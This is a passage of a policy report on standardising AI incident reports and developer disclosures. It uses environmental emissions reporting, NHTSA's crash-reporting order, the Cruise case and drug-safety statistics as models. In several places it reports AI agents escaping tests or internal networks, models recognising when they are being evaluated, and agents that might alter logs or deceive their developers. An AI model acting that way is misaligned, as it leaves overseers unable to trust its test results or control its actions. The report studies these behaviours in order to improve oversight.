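| Plain account of what happened, in order | Captures events that no category fits | 24 hours, then expanded |
| Start and end dates | Shows how long the incident lasted | 15 days |
| Date of detection, and who or what noticed | Measures the developer's monitoring | 15 days |
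| Type of event, and number of similar events covered | Makes reports countable, even when one covers many failures | 15 days |
| Setting and instructions | Separates tests from public use, and bad instructions from unexpected actions | 15 days |
| Tools and permissions, available and used | Shows how the agent was able to act and what access to remove | 15 days |
| Human approvals, required and given | Shows whether oversight existed in practice | 15 days |
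| Safeguards that worked, failed or were off | Provides evidence for rules about safeguards | 15 days |
| Harm, and the people or organisations affected | Shows severity and identifies victims who may need help | 15 days |
| Logs kept, their expiry dates, and whether an agent could alter them | Protects evidence for investigators | 15 days |
| Causes, first suspected and then confirmed | Helps other developers avoid the same failure | 15 days, then final |
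| Response, and evidence that it worked | Shows whether the same incident could happen again | 15 days, then final |

Every field should let the developer mark the answer as known, estimated or unknown. The harm field should also offer "none found", because a blank could mean that nobody was hurt or that nobody checked. The statute should make all 15 fields mandatory by the final report and let the agency change the wording and categories by rule. Routine near misses would still need only a type and a number in the quarterly count.

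## Making routine disclosures comparable and checking them

A company files an incident report only when something has gone wrong. The AI laws also require safety frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, which are due on a schedule or with each new model. Policymakers could use these documents to compare developers and to follow each one over time, but only if the companies measure the same things in the same way. Environmental regulators have worked on this problem since the 1980s, and researchers have tested how reliable the resulting data are.

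### How US facilities report emissions

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later the US Congress created the **Toxics Release Inventory**. Facilities in covered industries must report to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they have the equivalent of at least ten full-time employees and handle more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical in a year. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds made or processed, or 10,000 pounds used in some other way. The facility files a form for each chemical with the pounds it released to air, water and land, and the EPA publishes the figures by facility.

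The law doesn't require companies to measure anything new. They can use existing monitoring data or estimate their releases from engineering calculations, so two identical plants can report different amounts. Companies enter a code for the method they used.

The **Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program**, which began with emissions from 2010, is much stricter about methods. J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) lists three main types of reporter: industrial sites that emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year, suppliers of fuels and industrial gases whose products would cause that much in emissions, and sites that inject carbon dioxide underground. Emissions are measured in tonnes of "carbon dioxide equivalent", the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. About 8,200 large emitters must report, according to Chemnick's *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*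 (2026).

The programme's rules prescribe a calculation for each type of source. For a simple gas boiler it is:

**tonnes of carbon dioxide = fuel burned × heat content × emission factor ÷ 1,000**

The rules also supply default values. A plant that burns 500 million cubic feet of natural gas multiplies that volume by 0.001026 (million British thermal units of heat per cubic foot) and by 53.06 (kilograms of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units). The result is about 27,220 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is enough that the plant has to report. Many larger sources must test their fuel or measure the gas in their chimneys.

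The EPA's software flags missing or implausible entries as a company types them in. After submission, the agency compares the report with the facility's earlier reports and with those of similar facilities. A company notified of a substantial error generally has 45 days to correct it or explain why the number is right. These checks take little effort and catch misplaced decimal points very well, but they are much worse at catching false numbers that are plausible.

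### Outside verification in Europe

The EU relies on third parties to check emissions reports. Under its emissions trading system, which started in 2005, power plants and factories must hand over one allowance for every tonne they emit. At €70 per allowance, a plant that hid 10,000 tonnes would save €700,000.

A regulator first approves each plant's plan for monitoring its emissions. Every year an accredited verifier checks the plant's report against the plan and the plant's records, usually with a site visit. The verifier must be reasonably confident that any errors add up to less than 5% of total emissions, or 2% at plants that emit more than 500,000 tonnes.

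| | Toxics Release Inventory | US greenhouse gas programme | EU emissions trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Pounds of each chemical | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Same as the US programme |
| Method | Company's choice, with a code | Prescribed for each type of source | Plan approved by a regulator |
| Main check | EPA | EPA | Independent verifier, then regulator |
| Public data | By facility and chemical | By facility, with some details confidential | By installation |

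One weakness of verification is that the plant chooses and pays its verifier. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this problem with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution.

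This finding is relevant to Illinois, which will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028. Gujarat's plants are very different from AI companies, but auditors in any industry may be tempted to please the client if they want to be hired again. A state could assign the auditors itself and pay them out of the fees it already charges developers.

### Comparing reports with outside measurements

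*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the toxic releases companies reported with concentrations measured by EPA air monitors. Companies reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops. Monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from facilities too small to report, so a mismatch doesn't prove any particular company lied.

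They also looked at the first digits of the numbers. In many kinds of data, about 30% of values begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. For lead and nitric acid, the monitor readings fitted the pattern but the companies' figures did not. That suggests inaccurate reporting, which could come from rough estimates and rounding as well as dishonesty. An AI agency could run the same test if it had thousands of figures, but a handful of developers would report too few.

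The gap is clearer for methane, the main component of natural gas. *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (Sherwin et al., 2024) combines aerial surveys of six regions that produce about half of US onshore oil. It estimates that 2.95% of the gas produced there escaped, roughly three times the rate in the government's national inventory.

Much of the inventory is estimated by multiplying equipment counts by an average leak rate, which works poorly when a few sites leak enormous amounts. In 11 of the 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites accounted for at least half of all well-site emissions. Even if every company followed the prescribed method honestly, the total would still be far too low. A fixed method makes reports comparable, but independent measurement is needed to check their accuracy.

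AI tests can miss rare failures. If an agent causes serious trouble once in 10,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has about a 95% chance of missing it. Two developers could publish the same clean result from the same test even though both their agents have a problem.

### Whether disclosure lowered emissions

Several studies have found that companies cut emissions after they had to disclose them. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar and colleagues, 2021) examines a 2013 rule that made UK-listed companies report their emissions in their annual reports. It uses data from the EU emissions trading system to compare these companies' plants, before and after the rule, with plants owned by similar European companies. Emissions fell by about 8% relative to the comparison group.

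Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, found that greenhouse gas emissions at US facilities fell 7.9% after the EPA published their data. Tomar attributes much of the fall to managers comparing their facilities with competitors', which they could do only because everyone reported in the same units.

In *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, Yang, Muller and Liang (2021) found that US power plants that had to report to the greenhouse gas programme cut their carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity by 7% compared with plants that did not. But companies that owned both kinds of plant moved some of their emissions to the plants outside the programme, so part of the reported improvement was not a real reduction.

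These effects are modest, and they are a bonus for a law meant to gather evidence. But a company that changes its behaviour in response to a measure may do so in ways that make the measure less informative.

### Reductions that exist only on paper

A reporting threshold can make reported releases fall more than actual releases, even when no one is trying to cheat. For example, ten factories might each use 11,000 pounds of a solvent and release 2,000 pounds of it. If six of them cut their use by 10%, to 9,900 pounds, and release 1,800 pounds each, they fall below the 10,000-pound threshold and stop reporting to the Toxics Release Inventory.

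| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories reporting | 10 | 4 | −60% |
| Reported releases | 20,000 pounds | 8,000 pounds | −60% |
| Actual releases | 20,000 pounds | 18,800 pounds | −6% |

The greenhouse gas programme guards against this by making facilities keep reporting after they drop below the threshold. A facility can generally stop only after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes or three below 15,000. An AI law could include a similar rule, so that a developer whose revenue fell from $510 million to $490 million would keep reporting for a few years. Regulators would then still receive its data while it was under financial pressure.

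A change in method can also make reported emissions rise or fall when actual emissions haven't changed. The EPA's greenhouse gas programme originally counted a tonne of nitrous oxide as 310 tonnes of carbon dioxide, then lowered the figure to 298 and later to 265 as scientific estimates changed. A chemical plant that released exactly 1,000 tonnes of nitrous oxide every year would have seen its converted total fall from 310,000 tonnes to 265,000, a drop of almost 15%. Analysts can recalculate the older years because companies report the amount of each gas as well as the converted total.

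Companies can also report less by changing how they classify their activities. Natan and Miller (1998) found in *Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* that some of the largest reported cuts in waste came from companies reclassifying their recycling as part of production, which they didn't have to report. An AI developer could do something similar under SB 53, which requires a transparency report for a new or "substantially modified" model. If the developer described its updates as minor, it would publish fewer reports while changing its models just as much.

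### A reporting programme in limbo

The US greenhouse gas reporting programme may soon lose most of its participants. In September 2025 the Trump administration proposed ending it for 46 of its 47 source categories, starting with data for 2025. EPA (2025) said this would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. *EPA Proposes to Eliminate Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, gives that as a yearly figure. In the remaining category, oil and gas, EPA proposed ending reporting for local gas distribution and suspending the rest until 2034.

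As of early December 2026, the proposal isn't final and the duty to report still exists, but nobody has yet had to submit data for 2025. The EPA moved the deadline from 31 March 2026 to 30 October, and then to 10 March 2027 (EPA, 2026). The agency said the extra time would also let companies benefit from any changes it makes to the requirements for 2025.

Santarsiero (2026), in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America’s Greenhouse Gas Data*, describes an oil and gas industry that has tried to weaken methane reporting while preserving the federal greenhouse gas reporting system it relies on. Beveridge & Diamond's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* explains that states are expanding their own programmes. State data could fill part of the gap in federal data, but states may use different thresholds and methods.

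Congress ordered the programme in a spending law that left nearly all the details to the EPA, which made the programme easier to set up but easier to dismantle. An AI law should therefore set its core measures and yearly deadline in the statute itself, as CIRCIA's delays also suggest.

### How far AI developers' reports can be compared now

Researchers could check the emissions data because facilities used common units, kept the same identifying number from year to year, and either followed a fixed method or said which method they had used. The researchers also had outside measurements. Reports from AI developers mostly lack all of these.

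The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest survey of what developers publish, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covered 13 companies, with an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The large fall is partly due to a change of method, as with nitrous oxide. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions, and Wan and colleagues deliberately made several of the others stricter. The list of companies also changed. In 2024 every company prepared its own report, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the information for six of the 13, and companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. Some of the decline is real, since Wan and colleagues describe companies that no longer disclose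 things they used to, but measuring how much would require scoring both years on the same indicators.

The index also measures something different from safety. A company earns a point for disclosing a result whether the result is good or bad. It is a little like counting how many factories filed a form without adding up the pounds. This makes it a good guide to what a regulator could obtain from developers at present:

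| Disclosure | Companies, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of the model's capabilities | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat those tests | 2 |
| Tests of the model's risks, published at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of whether safeguards work | 3 |
| How far the training data overlap with the tests | 0 |
| Detailed statistics on how much people use the model | 0 |

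Nobody can calculate incident rates without the figures in the last row. The issue in the row above it affects nearly every published score, because a model that saw the questions during training may do well for the same reason as a student who has seen the exam.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 individual test results from 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model and test measure, the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of model and test, only one party had reported a result, so there was usually no second result to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases. Most of these tests concern capabilities rather than danger, but companies have less commercial reason to publish details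 about danger.

Inconsistent model names also make disclosures hard to compare. Reuel and colleagues found one model under labels such as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", and had to build a system to match them. An agency could avoid this by giving every model version a permanent number for the developer to use in its transparency reports, quarterly summaries and incident reports.

Researchers can put different companies' results on a single scale, but this doesn't make the results equivalent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) did so for ten models on seven indicators, had to estimate 13 of the 70 values, and warned that the underlying tests still differed.

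Suppose Developer A gives its model one attempt at each of a set of hacking tasks and reports that it solved 10% of them. Developer B gives its own model ten attempts at each of the same tasks and reports 65%. A reader who saw only the scores would think B's model was far more dangerous, but the models could be identical. If a model has an independent 10% chance of success on every attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If the law rewarded low scores, B would soon learn to test its model less thoroughly.

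### Safety frameworks that change without notice

Safety frameworks contain few numbers, so a reader mostly wants to know what the company promises and whether it used to promise more. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of 12 developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time, using every available public version. The developers' own accounts of their revisions omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, the accounts mentioned the type of commitment but not how it had changed.

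Of the changes Zhu traced, three-quarters weakened or removed a commitment. Developers failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. These figures should be treated with some caution because a language model did the first round of coding, no one besides Zhu independently coded the changes, and a commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened.

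Developers vary greatly in how easy they make this comparison. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing the changes with every revision of its main framework since version 2.2. xAI published five versions without explaining what had changed in any of them. Companies also replaced nine files with altered versions under the same web address or version label, so two people could have different documents with the same name.

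Zhu argues that the justification SB 53 requires for a material change is the wrong document, because a company can explain why it revised a framework without listing what it revised. A law could instead require a numbered list of every changed commitment, with the old and new wording side by side, and a permanent public copy of each version. This would take little work, because the company already has the text and software can find every difference in seconds.

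### Measures that a state could standardise now

A state can start standardising disclosures before it settles how to measure danger, because developers can already count some things about how they run and supervise their models.

| Measure | Possible definition | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hours | Total running time of agents with access to outside tools, split into tests, other internal use and customers' use | Faster agents do more in an hour, so the form should count actions too |
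| Control incidents per million agent hours | Incidents reported to the state, divided by agent hours | Better monitoring raises the rate |
| Monitoring coverage | Share of agent hours under automated monitoring, and share of alerts that a person reviewed within a day | A less sensitive monitor produces fewer alerts to review |
| Delay before risk assessment | Days from a model's first internal use to its first completed assessment | A company could complete a superficial assessment quickly |
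| Outside testing | Evaluators' days of access, the versions they tested, the safeguards in place and whether they could publish freely | Long access to the wrong version reveals little |

Incident counts are easier to compare when developers also report agent hours and the share of those hours they monitored. Suppose Developer A reports 12 control incidents in 3 million agent hours and Developer B reports 20 in 10 million. A has fewer incidents but twice the rate, at four per million hours against two. But A monitored 80% of its hours and B only 40%. If the monitors caught every incident in the hours they covered and nobody noticed any others, both developers had five incidents per million monitored hours, and B's overall rate looked lower only because it monitored a smaller share of its hours.

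These figures would fit best in the quarterly summaries of internal use. California lets companies choose the format of these summaries, and the summaries are confidential, so the public can't press for better ones. A one-page table in a fixed format would let the state compare developers each quarter and run automatic checks like the EPA's. If a company's agent hours fell by half while it announced three new models, someone at the agency could call and ask why. The state could then publish totals for all developers without revealing any one company's operations.

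A disclosure law would also need some outside measurement. Cloud providers' records could show whether a developer's reported agent hours are plausible, much as a factory's fuel bills indicate its emissions. Evaluators could rerun a few of the published tests. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that most of the 24 countries it assessed were weaker on evaluation and verification than on setting up institutions, so a state that did this would be ahead of most national governments.

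Developers can't yet report a standard number for three things that legislators would most like to compare: how much a model would help someone build a weapon, how likely it is to deceive its developer, and how safe it is overall. There is no agreed test for any of them, and tests quickly become too easy. Reuel and colleagues cite a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on a mathematics test, so that test can't show whether the next model is any better.

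For these subjects, a state could instead standardise the description that accompanies each result. It would list the model version, the safeguards in place, the tools available, the number of attempts, the time or money the testers spent, and who ran the test. This resembles the method code in the Toxics Release Inventory. The description wouldn't make A's 10% and B's 65% comparable, but it would stop readers from comparing them by mistake. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) have proposed such a reporting standard, STREAM, for chemical and biological tests.

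### Models that recognise a test

A deeper problem with tests of behaviour is that a product can be designed to behave differently when tested. In 2015 the EPA revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and pollute less during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official test was highly standardised, which made it easier for the software to detect. Researchers discovered the discrepancy by attaching portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

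AI models may behave differently when they are being tested, even if nobody programmed them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will behave better during one, but it makes a good result harder to trust.

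Volkswagen's case suggests that collecting data from ordinary operation as well as from tests would partly address this problem. This is another reason to prefer incident rates and monitoring coverage to a standard deception score. But ordinary use may rarely present a model with the situations that matter most, so a state would want both kinds of data. A large difference between their results would be worth investigating.

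### Keeping the measures useful

Critics of standard measures often cite Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to improve their score on it. Something similar happened when power companies shifted emissions to plants that didn't report. An AI developer could train its model on a required test, or count several incidents as one to lower its rate. Critics also worry that a law will preserve measures that seemed sensible in its first year, so companies spend time on numbers nobody needs while the state misses new kinds of risk.

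The usual response to outdated measures is to revise them periodically. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended that thresholds for intervention change over time, and that governments replace the metrics themselves if necessary. Revision helps, but each change makes trends harder to see, as the 2025 transparency index shows.

An agency can improve a measure and still keep most of the ability to compare results over time if companies report the old and new measures together for a year. Suppose that in 2027 the old measure is 40% and the new one is 60%. In 2028, companies report only the new measure, which falls to 45%, three-quarters of its earlier level. The agency can estimate that the old measure would have fallen by the same proportion, to about 30%. Economists link old and new price indices in a similar way. The estimate assumes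 that the two measures change by the same proportion, which is less likely the more they differ.

Revising the measures does less to prevent gaming, because companies can adapt to new measures too. The agency or its evaluators can do more by keeping some test questions secret, replacing them regularly, and checking a random sample of each company's counts against its logs. Counts such as agent hours need changing less often than tests, so it might be sensible to review the tests every year and the counts every three or four. New York's office could probably make these revisions by rule, but California would need a new statute for each one.

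## Turning reports into findings

Incident reports become evidence only after someone has checked, investigated and analysed them. SB 53 contains little about this work. Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports but doesn't authorise it to demand answers, documents or logs from the companies that file them. The table shows what a complete process needs.

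| Step | Work | Staff | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Check whether anyone is in danger and which reports need a closer look | An engineer on call | To warn other developers and possible victims |
| Follow-up | Fill gaps in the report and obtain evidence | Engineers who can read agents' logs | To require answers and the preservation of logs |
| Investigation | Establish why the incident happened | Security specialists, AI researchers and a lawyer | To subpoena records, interview staff and inspect systems |
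| Coding | Merge duplicates and assign categories | Two trained coders | To overrule the company's own label |
| Analysis | Calculate rates and look for unusual patterns | A statistician | To collect exposure data |
| Sharing | Tell developers and other agencies what to check | A technical writer | To pass on lessons from confidential reports |
| Publication | Release data and findings | A statistician and a lawyer | To publish over a company's objection |

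### The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

The closest working example is a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Since 2021, the order has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. Automated driving systems do all the driving in at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems steer and control speed while a human stays responsible.

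Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, or an air bag went off. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and reports of less serious crashes, including any likely to have caused more than $1,000 of property damage, are due the following month.

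Under the order, the deadline runs from "notice", which can be a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company hasn't verified it. An AI law with the same rule would stop a developer from delaying a report by delaying its own inquiry. But the order carries high penalties. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

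In 2025, NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order, which had required companies to report the most serious crashes within one day. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, a 2026 filing on the order's costs, explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days, and that most companies called the agency about the worst crashes anyway. A 24-hour deadline in an AI law is similarly pointless unless someone at the agency is on duty to read the notice.

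The same amendment stopped requiring companies with no crashes to confirm that every month. This reduced paperwork, but NHTSA can no longer tell from its files whether a company that filed nothing had no crashes or forgot to report them. An AI agency that covers fewer than ten large developers could ask each for a one-line confirmation every quarter with almost no extra work.

### How many staff the agency needs

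NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year. It estimates that an analyst can screen three-quarters of them in 15 minutes each and needs about two hours for each of the rest. The total is 6,582 hours a year, which is less than the work of four full-time employees and costs about $708,000. The companies spend almost three times as many hours preparing the reports.

This estimate covers only the decision about which crashes to investigate. At NHTSA's average of 41 minutes per report, an AI agency could screen 200 reports in about 140 hours. If it then investigated five incidents, with three people spending two months on each, it would need about 4,500 more hours. A legislature that based the agency's funding on the expected number of reports would therefore give it far too little. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the California report that shaped SB 53, told CalMatters that the law's effect depends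 heavily on how the state implements and enforces it.

### The Cruise report

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise employees didn't mention the dragging when they described the crash to NHTSA by video call the next morning. They tried to show a video of the crash, but technical problems kept the dragging from playing. Cruise sent NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but its written report and an update eight days later both left out the dragging. Cruise first described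 it in a report on 3 November.

Cruise paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* in September 2024. It later paid a $500,000 criminal fine and accepted a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms. The $2 million total is no more than SB 53 allows for two violations. Losing the state's trust hurt Cruise much more. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its driverless permits three weeks after the crash, partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

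The wording of NHTSA's form made the omission easier to punish. The form requires a description of events before, during and after the crash, so a report that ended when the car first stopped was clearly incomplete. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement". A developer that described an agent's escape but not what the agent did next could argue that it had met that requirement.

The case also shows why an agency needs original evidence as well as a written account. Anyone who watched the full video could see that the written report was wrong. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to the video is logs that the agents could not alter. The agency could compare the logs with the written account for the most serious reports and for a random sample of reports.

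### From filings to distinct incidents

Counting incidents requires first merging the reports that describe the same one. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) started with 3,773 filings about automated driving under NHTSA's order and had 2,450 crashes left after removing old versions, duplicates, crashes in parking lots and cases in which the system wasn't on. Counting rows in the public file would have overstated that number by 54%.

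Companies also fill in the same field differently. When a car had nobody at the wheel, Waymo, the largest US operator of driverless taxis, entered "None" for the type of driver, while Cruise entered "Remote". An analyst who searched only for "None" in the 2021–2024 data would have found 456 driverless crashes, 455 of them Waymo's, so Cruise would have seemed to have almost none.

Even a factual field can mean something different for an automated fleet. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was. Jang explains that fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving itself, whatever the damage, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the automated cars were in worse condition. An AI agency could have the same problem if it used "the developer shut the model down" as a sign of severity, because a cautious developer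 would do so more often.

Software can help classify reports, but its classifications reflect the point of view of the company that wrote them. Jang used a language model to classify the written accounts. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one. The model classified only seven of them that way, apparently because the operators' descriptions suggested otherwise. An agency that used a model to classify AI incidents would need people to check a sample against logs.

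### Why counts need a denominator

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page that publishes the data, warns that a company may report more crashes simply because it has more vehicles on the road. A company may also report more because its vehicles have better sensors. Some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately, while other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains.

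Researchers have had to find mileage data outside the federal crash reports. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) combined those reports with mileage that Waymo and Cruise had filed with a California regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated Waymo's miles in four cities from totals the company had announced. Its estimate was about 116 million, with a plausible range of 100 million to 130 million, so the crash rate could be anywhere from 4.8 to 6.3 per million miles.

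The crash reports can support strong conclusions when combined with the number of miles driven. Jang cites a 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Without the mileage, nobody could have learned this from the federal data, however complete the reports were.

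However, researchers could do this only for companies that chose to release their mileage. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, point out that the operator often has the best exposure data and also an interest in the result. A legal duty to report the figures would reduce this problem. NHTSA imposed one on Cruise after the false report, requiring it to report its mileage and number of vehicles at least every 90 days, broken down by postal code and by whether a safety driver was present. An AI law could require every large developer to report equivalent figures from the start.

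### Calculating a rate for AI agents

Suppose Developer A reports 30 incidents in 10 million agent-hours and Developer B reports 20 in 2 million.

| | Incidents | Agent-hours | Incidents per million hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 30 | 10 million | 3 | 2.0 to 4.3 |
| Developer B | 20 | 2 million | 10 | 6.1 to 15.4 |

A has more incidents than B, but its rate is less than a third of B's. The confidence intervals, which assume independent incidents, don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. With a tenth of the data, it could. Three incidents in 1 million hours for A and two in 200,000 hours for B would give the same rates, but the intervals would overlap, running from 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per million hours for A and from 1.2 to 36 for B.

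B's agents may still be as safe as A's if B's do more dangerous work. Suppose all 50 incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, on which A spent 1.5 million hours and B spent 1 million. Both developers would then have 20 incidents per million hours of hacking tests. Lin and colleagues call this a domain mismatch. For cars, it arises when one company drives in heavy city traffic and another on quiet suburban roads.

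Developers should break down their exposure figures by type of work. The best unit for these figures depends on what the agency wants to know.

| Question | Exposure to report |
|---|---|
| How often do agents escape from tests? | Test runs, by type of test and level of isolation |
| How often do agents misuse their access? | Agent-hours with access to the internet or to live systems |
| Are agents more dangerous when nobody approves their actions? | Actions, split by whether a person had to approve them |
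| Did an update make a model worse? | Agent-hours for each model version |
| How often do customers' agents cause trouble? | Agent-hours and tasks in public use |

Developers should already have most of these figures, since they track use for billing and capacity planning. The definition of an agent-hour would also have to specify how to count copies. If ten copies of a model work on one task for an hour, developers should report ten agent-hours.

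### Spotting unusual patterns without exposure data

Drug regulators often don't know how many people take a drug, so they look for side effects that make up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, a method called **disproportionality analysis**. Suppose an AI agency has 1,000 reports, 200 of them about one model.

| | Unauthorised access | Other incidents | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
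| Model X | 30 | 170 | 200 | 15% |
| All other models | 20 | 780 | 800 | 2.5% |

**reporting ratio = 15% ÷ 2.5% = 6**

Unauthorised access is six times as common among reports on Model X as among reports on other models. A widely used rule in drug safety flags a drug and a side effect if this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the pair, and the chi-squared statistic is at least 4. Here the statistic is about 50, so an analyst should look into Model X.

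The ratio of 6 does not mean that Model X is six times as likely as the other models to break into a system. If people used Model X for 100 million agent-hours and all the other models together for 10 million, its rate of unauthorised access would be 0.3 per million hours, about a seventh of the others' rate of 2.

The ratio can also rise when a model becomes safer. If Model X's developer fixed an unrelated fault that had caused 100 of the other incidents, unauthorised access would account for 30 of 100 reports and the ratio would double to 12. A model ten times as dangerous as its rivals in every way would have a ratio of about 1, because its mix of incidents would be the same as theirs.

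Duplicate reports can produce a false alarm. If 25 of the 30 reports described one misconfigured test, merging those 25 would leave six incidents of unauthorised access among 176, and the ratio would fall to about 1.4. An analyst who sees a high ratio should read the reports, look for a shared cause, and ask the developer for exposure data before drawing conclusions about risk.

Jang's study uses a similar approach to compare automated and human driving. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The comparison covers every company that files reports, including those that keep their mileage secret. But Jang states that it can't show whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

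### What public incident databases can support

Anyone can already search the AI Incident Database, which held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025, mostly from news reports. An agency can use it to find kinds of harm that nobody had predicted and to test a reporting form on realistic cases. The agency can also compare it, as a second list, with its own reports to estimate how many incidents it has missed.

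The news-based incident database is a poor source for trends. Abraham and colleagues found almost no relationship between its monthly counts of driverless car incidents and the collisions companies had to report to California, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is perfect. Allowing for a delay of up to six months in news coverage didn't strengthen the correlation much. Journalists cover a crash because it is unusual or shocking, so the database reflects what was newsworthy more than how often cars crashed.

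News coverage is likely to be even less complete for frontier AI, because an agent's escape inside a developer's network, unlike a car crash on a public street, may have no outside witness. California alleges that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of more than 80 escapes. If that is correct, a database built from public sources could have contained at most about a third of them.

The database's founder had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that this mostly hasn't happened, because a company that documents harm creates evidence for people who want to sue it. McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents, for which they already have ways to share information. This would be politically easier and would cover agents that break into other companies, but it could miss an agent that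 deceives its developer without breaching anyone's security.

### Monitoring incidents like outbreaks

Public health agencies also have to act on incomplete data. Abraham and colleagues propose that AI agencies borrow public health methods and assign each type of incident to one of six phases: no known cases, rare, rapidly expanding, common and uncontrolled, common but controlled, or rare and controlled. Agencies would use the phase to help choose a response. A rare type might need only occasional monitoring, while a rapidly expanding one might justify mandatory reports or audits.

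An analyst would first correct the counts for late reports, divide them by a measure of use, and adjust for media attention. The analyst would then use statistical software to look for lasting changes in the adjusted rate. A panel of experts would choose the phase, because Abraham and colleagues found that the statistics were not good enough on their own. When they applied the same rules to the news-based data and to California's collision reports, the two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

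Their evidence that experts can do better is weak. They identified the main changes in driverless car risk using the news database and their knowledge of where companies were operating, but they already knew the industry's history. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so that miles driven largely determine the number of incidents. An expert who assumes this can't discover that a new version is more dangerous, which is one of the main things a regulator needs to know.

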